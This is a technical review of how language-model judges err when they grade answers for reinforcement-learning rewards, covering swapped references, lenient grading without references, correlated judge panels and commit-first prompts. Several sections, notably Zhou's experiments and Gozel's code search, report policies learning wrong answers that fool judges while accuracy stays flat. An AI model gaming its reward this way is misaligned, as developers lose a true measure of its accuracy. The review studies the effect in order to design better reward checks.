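Separating the two questions improved error detection only slightly. Ma and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well their model found incorrect sentences. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. A model trained on correctness labels alone scored 0.319. Adding the faithfulness step and the written reason raised the score to 0.338, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 0.345. Both models have 32 billion parameters. Their low scores suggest that judging truth from memory is difficult even for a model trained to do it.

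### Three hard cases

The ham sausage sentence is hard for a judge of support to classify, because it is true but the documents do not contain it. Several recent prompts include an explicit rule for such cases. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to classify a fact as hallucinated if it is true only according to knowledge from outside the source, but to allow reasonable paraphrase and strictly logical inference. This rule is right for a reward like the one Ben Shoham and colleagues used, which required every stated fact to come from the business's own financial records, but it would be wrong for training a model to answer general questions truthfully.

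Out-of-date references are harder to handle. Suppose the reference gives last year's champion and the policy gives this year's. A judge of agreement should reject the policy's answer. The reward will be wrong because the reference is wrong, but the developer can correct the reference. A judge that relied on memory could accept the answer and give a better reward here, but it would wrongly reject a new champion when the reference is newer than its training data. It is therefore usually safer to have the judge follow the reference and to keep the references current.

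An agent may also give a right answer that it never looked up. The judge should accept that answer if the reward is for correctness, but reject it if the reward is for finding and using evidence. In the second case, the judge may wrongly accept the answer because it matches the judge's own prior knowledge. Answers from memory also tend to be less reliable. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims without support in any retrieved page scored lowest for factual accuracy.

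Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, used GRPO to train models that answer questions from a set of documents, with separate rewards for the answer and for its support. Ordinary code compared the final answer with the known one, while an open-weight judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checked the reasoning. One question required the average income in the home country of the creator of the series *MacGruder and Loud*. The untrained model correctly identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, but confused him with another person in the documents and concluded that he was English. It still gave the American figure of \$59,039, which was the right answer, but the judge failed the reasoning on all four of its checks.

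The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human verdicts on 500 pieces of reasoning 93% of the time, averaged over the four checks. It agreed 91.6% of the time on whether the cited documents supported the claims, passing 25 cases that people failed and failing 17 that people passed. Adding its reward for support also raised the accuracy of the trained 7-billion-parameter models by an average of 1.75 points, measured by rule-based comparison with known answers.

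### Swapping the reference answer

Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge's beliefs override a reference answer, using thirteen judges and four sets of questions. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, PopQA covers famous and obscure people and things, SciQ covers science, and FreshQA has questions whose answers change at different speeds. They used about 1,000 questions from each of the first three sets and about 450 from FreshQA.

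Each question has an original reference $r^o$ and a swapped reference $r^s$. GPT-4o wrote a sentence stating each of them, $c^o$ and $c^s$, and people checked the results. Every judge then graded both sentences against both references:

| | Answer states the original | Answer states the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | Accept | Reject |
| Swapped reference | Reject | Accept |

For $N$ questions, the judge's accuracy with the original references is

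$$\text{ACC}^o = \frac{\text{right verdicts on } (r^o, c^o) \text{ and } (r^o, c^s)}{2N}$$

and $\text{ACC}^s$ is the same for the swapped references. The main measure is the gap,

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$$

A judge that only compares the answer with the reference should have a gap of about zero.

Lee and colleagues used two main kinds of swap. A random swap replaced an answer with one of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same set. For example, the number of University of California schools changed from 10 to 126. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might believe, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers kept only the plausible swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

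Three of the judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, were closed-source. The other ten were open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including two Qwen "thinking" models trained to reason before they reply. The judges graded with a widely used prompt from OpenAI, which defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and does not contradict it.

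The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy eight of the judges lost when the references changed.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
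| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, when the reference answers were randomly swapped. It accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that did not, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer matched.

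GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any setting, and most of its errors were accepting answers that didn't match the reference. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted 98.8% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also 8.2% of those that gave the original answer. The smaller Qwen thinking model accepted 76% of the original answers. If a policy were trained with GPT-4o as the judge on references that conflict with the judge's prior knowledge, it would often get no reward for matching them. With the small thinking model as the judge, it would usually be rewarded for either the reference answer or the one that fits the judge's prior knowledge.

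### Is belief the cause?

Lee and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the judges' beliefs cause the errors. In one experiment on NQ-Open, they selected questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then replaced the reference with that answer. The gap nearly disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow the grading instructions when the swapped reference agreed with their beliefs.

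This result is less clear-cut than it looks. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, so a judge that always graded from memory should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones. Instead, the judges graded about equally well with both. One explanation is that judges are less confident on questions they get wrong and follow either reference. Another is that a judge's wrong answers are usually plausible, and plausible swaps cause smaller gaps.

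The other two pieces of evidence suggest that the gap grows with the strength of the judge's belief. Every judge had a larger gap when the swapped reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was someone obscure. A judge knows a lot about which films Dwayne Johnson was in, so it has more reason to disbelieve the reference. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones, presumably because judges have firmer beliefs about facts that stayed the same throughout their training data.

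Neither comparison changes only the judge's belief, since famous names and stable facts may differ from obscure names and changing facts in other ways. But Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's written reasoning in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference with its prior knowledge. Written reasoning does not always show what produced a verdict, but these cases and the patterns across questions together make belief the most likely cause.

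### How much the random swaps exaggerate

Random swaps produce strange references. A person asked to grade against a key that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy might well conclude that the key was broken. If a bug had shuffled a developer's answer key, a judge that rejected everything would do less damage than one that rewarded the policy for nonsense. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's task is to follow the reference whether or not it makes sense. That justifies counting the verdicts as errors, but it doesn't show that such references are common.

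Plausible swaps are closer to what happens in practice, where a reference may be out of date, slightly wrong, or right about something that changed after the judge's training. GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points on these swaps, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o rejected 29% of the answers that matched a plausible swapped reference, compared with 5% of those that matched the original.

The effect on a training run also depends on how often the references contradict the judge's prior knowledge. If a share $f$ of them do, the judge's overall accuracy falls by roughly $f$ times the gap. GPT-4o's gap for plausible swaps on NQ-Open is 13.0 points, so its accuracy falls by about 0.65 points if 5% of the references contradict what it knows. If training is meant to teach the policy facts newer than the judge's training data, most of the references could do so.

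Tang and colleagues designed their method to help models use information that appeared after the models were trained. Their reward came from GPT-4.1, which lost 11.0 points on NQ-Open with plausible swaps. Their experiment probably avoided most of this problem because its passages came from a 2016 question set whose facts were likely in GPT-4.1's training data. The problem would be a greater concern for a developer who used the same judge to teach a policy this month's news.

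Lee and colleagues measured only grading and trained no policy, so their gaps cannot be read as losses in a trained model's accuracy.

### Prompts that forbid outside knowledge

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge not to use its prior knowledge, as Tang and colleagues did. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks whether quotations from clinical guidelines support medical claims, uses a stricter prompt. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, not world knowledge. It may read the question to learn which patient the claim is about, but may not count the question as support. If it cannot decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

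Lee and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4o. They warned it in the prompt that the reference "may differ from your own knowledge" and told it to rely on the reference anyway. They also tried showing GPT-4o worked examples of grading with swapped references, asking it to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. The table gives the gap in percentage points for two of the four sets.

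| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Outside knowledge forbidden | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote after reasoning | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

Across all four sets, telling the judge not to use outside knowledge cut the gap by 30–40% for random swaps but by only 5–14% for plausible ones, which are more realistic. The instruction is easy to add, but a developer who relies on it alone with a judge like GPT-4o will still get many verdicts from memory.

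Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on every set, for example from 8.4 to 2.1 points on FreshQA. With random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, because GPT-4o used the reasoning to explain why the reference had to be wrong. References in a real training run are rarely absurd, so reasoning may still be worth using, although it is slower than a one-word verdict.

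The wording of the prompt can also make the gap worse. With a grading prompt taken from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones, much larger than with OpenAI's prompt.

### Do more capable judges still do this?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not fix the problem, based mainly on evidence about model size. Among judges that reply without reasoning, larger models do no better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap is larger for Qwen3-30B than for Qwen3-4B, and larger for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model has more prior knowledge for the reference to contradict.

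The results for GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B don't fit this conclusion. On SciQ with random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B has a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The two versions are the same size, so the difference probably comes from training the model to reason. Size also seems to matter among models with that training, since the thinking version of Qwen3-4B has a gap of 40.0 points. Prompting GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect, which suggests that the training matters more than the written reasoning. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5's training to show whether it also explains GPT-5's result.

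The study therefore gives good reason to distrust GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges when references conflict with common knowledge, and much less reason to distrust GPT-5. A developer who picks an older or smaller judge to save money may get one that is more likely to grade from memory.

### Newer judges and source documents

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and Lee and colleagues tested only question answering with short references. Research from later in 2026 tests newer judges and longer sources, but less directly.

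*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a phone assistant that answers students' questions about policies. The judge was given the same retrieved text as the assistant and scored each answer from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.67 for whether the text supported the answer, and human raters gave 1.63. For correctness, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24, so the judge was clearly more lenient. Agreement between the judge and the human raters on individual answers was only moderate for support and slight for correctness. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have much prior knowledge of the details of student policies, so this test gave little opportunity for such knowledge to affect the scores.

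*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that judges relied heavily on the text when deciding whether a software agent had called a tool with the right values. They tended to compare each value with those visible in their input, and were less likely to accept a correct value if the input did not show it, for example because a long tool output had been truncated. Supplying a reference value worked out from the full history made all six judges better at telling right values from wrong ones.

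The tasks differ, which would explain why this finding seems to contradict the swapped-reference results. A judge's training data doesn't include what one particular tool returned to one particular agent, so the judge has no prior knowledge that conflicts with the reference. The same reasoning would explain why judges followed references about fast-changing facts. Following the reference closely can also cause errors, because a judge that sees only one reference value may reject another that is also correct. The judges here were specialised scoring models and open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the strongest closed-source judges.

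More detailed guidance about what counts as evidence can also help. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models that listen to audio make claims the recording does not support. It compares each successive version of its judge with human graders. Adding a reference rubric for each question improved the judge most, and refining the prompt improved it further. Letting the judge search the web changed little. The final judge agreed with people only 4.2 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other.

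A developer can run the swap test on any closed-source judge before training, because it requires only the judge's verdicts. A test with 200 questions requires 800 verdicts. If the judge's task is to decide whether a source document supports an answer, the developer can change a fact in the document and make the same change in the answer. The test should use plausible changes and the prompt planned for training, since GPT-4o's results varied so much with the prompt and with how plausible the changes were.

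## Judging an answer without knowing the right one

In the swapped-reference study, the judges' own knowledge interfered with their grading, but a judge without a reference answer needs that knowledge. If it lacks the knowledge or doesn't work out the answer, it tends to accept answers that look right, so the reward can be wrong.

In a formal logic example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution derived "Controlled" from two facts, "Operational" and "Dispensers", without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, perhaps because they filled in the missing rule.

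Accepting wrong answers seems to be a common error among judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), it accounted for 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found similar leniency in experiments covering three languages.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can grade answers to a question that it gets wrong itself. Experts in business and finance wrote 160 of the 200 questions, with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench, with reference answers from GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found and corrected 15 wrong or inconsistent reference answers among those 40, including one that gave the area of a triangle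 as 0 instead of 3.

Six models answered every question, which produced 1,200 answers. Three analysts with degrees in finance graded each answer, marking it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers then removed answers without a clear human verdict, leaving 1,036. Five of the six models graded these as judges. GPT-4o was the only closed-source judge.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The figures come from the paper's revised version.

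| Judge | No reference, judge was right | No reference, judge was wrong | Human reference, judge was right | Human reference, judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Without a reference answer, most of the judges did little better than chance at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. GPT-4o's overall agreement of 0.47 does not show this, because GPT-4o had answered most of the questions correctly.

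GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it got wrong rose to 0.81 when it was given a human-written reference, so those questions were not hard to grade for a judge that had the answer. The margins of error in this table are wide, up to 0.14 either way, but all five judges improved with a reference.

The judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a human reference. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its agreement was 0.52 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.13 on the others.

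Qwen2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts more often (0.63 overall) than GPT-4o did with no reference (0.47) or with its own (0.52). For this task, a good answer key mattered more than a much stronger judge. When the judges picked the better of two answers instead of grading one, Qwen no longer did better than GPT-4o with its own references.

A developer could have a model write the references and pay people only to check them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge had human-written references and 0.61 when it had GPT-4o answers that people had checked, a difference within the margin of error. The checking matters because deliberately wrong references lowered agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the judge had no reference.

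References help less when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on a task with one acceptable answer. Part of that gain was automatic, because a correct answer on that task repeats the reference. On a task with many acceptable outputs, a judge with only a reference scored about 0.55, no better than a judge with nothing to consult, and flagged correct sentences as errors.

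### A pass rate that rises while accuracy stays flat

Krumdick and colleagues graded a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy also adapts to the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of this adaptation on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using the open-weight model Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy on 1,319 separate test questions.

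The judge's pass rate $p$ depends on three quantities: the policy's accuracy $a$, the true-positive rate $t$ (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and the false-positive rate $f$ (the share of wrong answers that it accepts):

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651, so

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

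The judge passed 72% of the answers when only 21% were right, and most of the answers it passed were wrong.

After training, the pass rate averaged 0.94 over three runs, while accuracy was still about 0.20. Accuracy had barely moved and the judge already accepted nearly all right answers, so by the equation, almost the whole increase had to come from false positives. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, $f$ rose to 0.906.

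For training, $t - f$ matters more than the pass rate because it is the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. It fell from 0.313 to 0.059 in that run. GRPO cancels out leniency that applies equally to every answer, but it can't restore the difference between right and wrong answers that the judge's rewards have lost.

Zhou suggests that a judge given a finished answer scores how plausible it is, which is easier than checking it, and that training on those scores therefore favours wrong answers that look plausible. A test with the original judge kept fixed supports this. On a subset of 128 questions, that judge accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's, so the answers had changed, not only the judge. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers. When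 Zhou repeated the training with the answer key providing the rewards, the judge's overestimate of the policy did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three points.

The prompt may have made the judge more lenient. It told the judge to solve the problem independently, but also to "never assign zero merely because no answer key is shown". Wording had a large effect in another of Zhou's tests, where Llama 3.1 8B judged computer programs. It accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones with a strict prompt, but 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones with a more balanced prompt.

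### How much depends on a weak policy

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1 - a$$

A judge can overestimate a policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers the policy gets wrong. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the overestimate can't exceed ten percentage points.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and requiring a rigid output format. When the same model could reason, it was right 84% of the time on a variant of the problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On the factual questions in TruthfulQA, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. The jump to a 94% pass rate therefore applies to a policy that fails most of its problems. But developers often train on hard problems, because the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that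 are all correct. Even with reasoning on, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

The result also varied between models. In three of five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, whose judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers.

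Zhou didn't train with GRPO or with a closed-source judge. GRPO also reinforces whichever answers the judge prefers, so it gives the policy the same incentive, but the effect could be larger or smaller than with DPO.

*Cliff* (2026) found that models that solve mathematics problems well are also good at finding the first mistake in a student model's solution. The paper's judge rarely rejected a correct solution, and it accepted roughly 10% of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that finding a mistake may be much easier than solving the problem, at least when the judge can see the working.

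A recent closed-source judge can still be very lenient if the developer asks it the wrong question. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When the researchers asked whether the reasons were correct, it gave 84% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. It rated a useful explanation, one that would get the request allowed if the person acted on it, above a useless one only 62% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 97% when the researchers instead asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

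### Why judges from other families did not help

If judges made different mistakes, a developer could catch most false positives by requiring several judges to agree. Zhou tested this by having other open-weight models judge the same answers.

| Judge | False positives before training | False positives after | $t - f$ before | $t - f$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (also the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
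| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The policy had trained only against Qwen3-4B, but its wrong answers became more convincing to every judge. The three-judge panel still accepted 55% of them and rejected more than a third of the right answers. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

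If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers. To see why it accepted more, suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible and that two judges each accept exactly those, so each has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, the pair would accept 25% of wrong answers, but it accepts 50% because both judges accept the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the pair accepts all of them.

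Zhou's general argument uses a number $s$ for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and $q_i(s)$ for the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$ and the judges otherwise decide independently, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is the rate it would have if the judges' errors were independent. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, because under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection, a more plausible wrong answer is at least as likely to pass as a less plausible one.

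The argument makes the simplifying assumption that a single shared quality drives all the judges' decisions, but one experiment suggests that this is close to the truth. When Zhou trained the policy against the three-judge panel, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had evidently learned something that was not specific to those three judges.

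Closed-source judges share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with

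$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. However many judges a developer added at that correlation, the panel would never be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models, including a Gemini model, re-judged 92 medical cases that a specialised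 scoring model had got wrong. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a remedy that uses the same judge. The judge receives the question and the policy's answer. Before comparing the two answers, it must write its own after the words "My answer:". It accepts the policy's answer only if they match.

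In a test on 128 questions after training, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain. Making it write its own answer first cut this false positive rate to 1.2%. Its own answers were right 97% of the time, so it could have caught the errors under the first prompt too. The same change cut Llama 3.1 8B's false positive rate to 3.5%.

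Zhou concludes that a judge becomes anchored to an answer if it reads that answer before committing to its own. The reply format may also have contributed. Zhou's standard judge had to give its score before its explanation and could write at most 256 tokens. If the first prompt kept that format, the judge had little chance to work through the problem before scoring, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from committing to an answer first.

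Withholding the policy's answer from the judge altogether works equally well. The judge solves the problem, and a program checks whether the judge's answer matches the policy's. On the full test set, this method accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

Zhou then repeated the training with this check as the reward. Across three runs, the check accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same. Training against the answer key had raised accuracy by only three points, so there may have been little to gain from such short runs.

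Developers who copy a standard judge prompt are unlikely to get this protection. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 default judge set-ups from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had it work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, much like the prompt with which Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers.

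### The limit, and the price in tokens

Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently of the policy's, and accepts only an exact match. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes of any kind, so

$$f \le 1 - (\text{judge's accuracy})$$

The limit on how many wrong answers the judge accepts depends on its accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong, which may be harder than average. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems in Zhou's test, which gives a limit of about 7%. The actual rate was close to 1%, since two wrong answers often differ. The limit also helps detect anchoring. If a judge with a 7% error rate is supposed to solve each problem independently but accepts 72% of wrong answers, the answers it reads must be influencing it.

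The same rule causes false negatives. If a judge can solve only 60% of the problems that the policy gets right, it will reject the policy's right answers to the other 40%, because its own answers don't match. The method also needs answers that a program or judge can compare exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

Solving the problem takes more tokens than giving a score. In the experiments with Gemma as the policy, Zhou allowed 256 tokens for an ordinary verdict and 2,048 for the judge's own solution. At GPT-5-mini's price of \$2 per million output tokens, using the full allowance in the small run of 30,720 verdicts would cost about \$16 for ordinary verdicts and \$126 for solutions. Programming problems can cost far more, because Zhou allowed 24,576 tokens to solve each one and another 12,288 to judge the candidate.

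A developer can avoid most of the extra cost by withholding the policy's answer from the judge. The judge's solution then depends only on the question, so one solution can serve all eight rollouts in a group. This reduces the small run's cost to about \$16. The judge can also solve the problems before training starts, so that training never waits for it. But one mistake then affects the whole group. If the judge's answer is wrong and no rollout matches it, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. If one rollout matches it, GRPO reinforces that wrong answer over the other seven, some of which may be right.

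Another model can also supply the answer. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, a separate model worked out the expected value before seeing the value under review. Even an 8-billion-parameter model did this well enough to improve the verdicts of a 27-billion-parameter judge.

### When the judge gets the answer wrong

Making the judge commit to its own solution first can backfire if the judge can't solve the task. Zhou tested this without training, by generating 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and keeping one that the judge accepted, if there was one. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the judge's pass rate for the selected programs exceeded their true success rate by 38 percentage points, and committing to a solution first cut this gap to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

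Gozel found the same with a closed-source judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches of eight, and each new batch started from the two best-scoring programs. Half of each score came from tests that the search could use, and half from Opus. Gozel also ran hidden tests on every program but didn't use the results in the search.

One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. Many of the programs also merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus quoted the faulty line as a reason to give full marks. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. When Opus had to solve the task first, no program that failed the hidden tests scored that high.

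The other informative task was to read durations written as text. In the two ordinary runs, 37 and 41 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. When Opus committed to a solution first, the numbers rose to 50 and 75. Opus's own program accepted badly written durations that it should have rejected. In one run, the search ended with programs that had an average score of 0.99 but passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as Opus's program.

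Checking whether a judge can solve a task itself can give a cheap warning of this problem. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the hidden tests on its solutions. Opus solved the range task once and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time. When Haiku was the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs failed the hidden tests despite scoring at least 0.8. The check cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

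A developer should still worry about a success rate of one in three. Opus's committed solution to the range task was correct in the run Gozel recorded, but another attempt could easily have produced a wrong one, and the search would have favoured the same mistake. The evidence is limited to four small tasks, two of which showed no problem under any judge. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the tests and run records so that others can check the results.

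The check requires some problems with trusted answers. A developer can also use such answers to estimate the judge's errors and correct the pass rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half.

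## What the trained model takes over from the judge's beliefs

A judge scores only answers to the training questions, so its beliefs affect the policy's answers to new questions only if the policy has learned them. Yue and Vance measured this effect across 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Verdicts on single answers had almost no effect on how the policy answered new questions. But when a judge rejected most of the right answers to one kind of question, the policy largely stopped answering questions of that kind.

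### The experiment

Yue and Vance trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run used GRPO and was the same size as the small run in the cost estimates above. The 750 training questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open, and each appeared about five times. The test used about 750 other questions from the same set.

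The runs differed mainly in how answers were graded. Some used an answer key. Others used a judge without access to a reference answer, either one of five open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters or the closed-source Claude Sonnet 5.5. In another set of runs, the open-weight judge Qwen3.5-9B had access to the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

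The open-weight judges answered "Yes" or "No", and the program accepted an answer if the probability of "Yes" exceeded a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore also raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. A stricter prompt was less effective, because Qwen3.5-9B still accepted 68% of one policy's answers and 76% of the other's when told to say "Yes" only if it was certain. A developer whose closed-source judge returns no probabilities may therefore find it hard to make the judge stricter.

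### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient judge rewards some wrong answers, and the policy memorises them. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

An artificial grader gave a cleaner measurement by rewarding 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could learn. After policies were trained with this grader, it rewarded 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

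Repetition caused most of the memorising. When a question came up a second time, the share of wrong answers that the judge rewarded rose by 12 points. Adding 100 training steps without more repeats raised it by at most 3 points. A developer with plenty of questions could avoid much of the problem by using each one only once.

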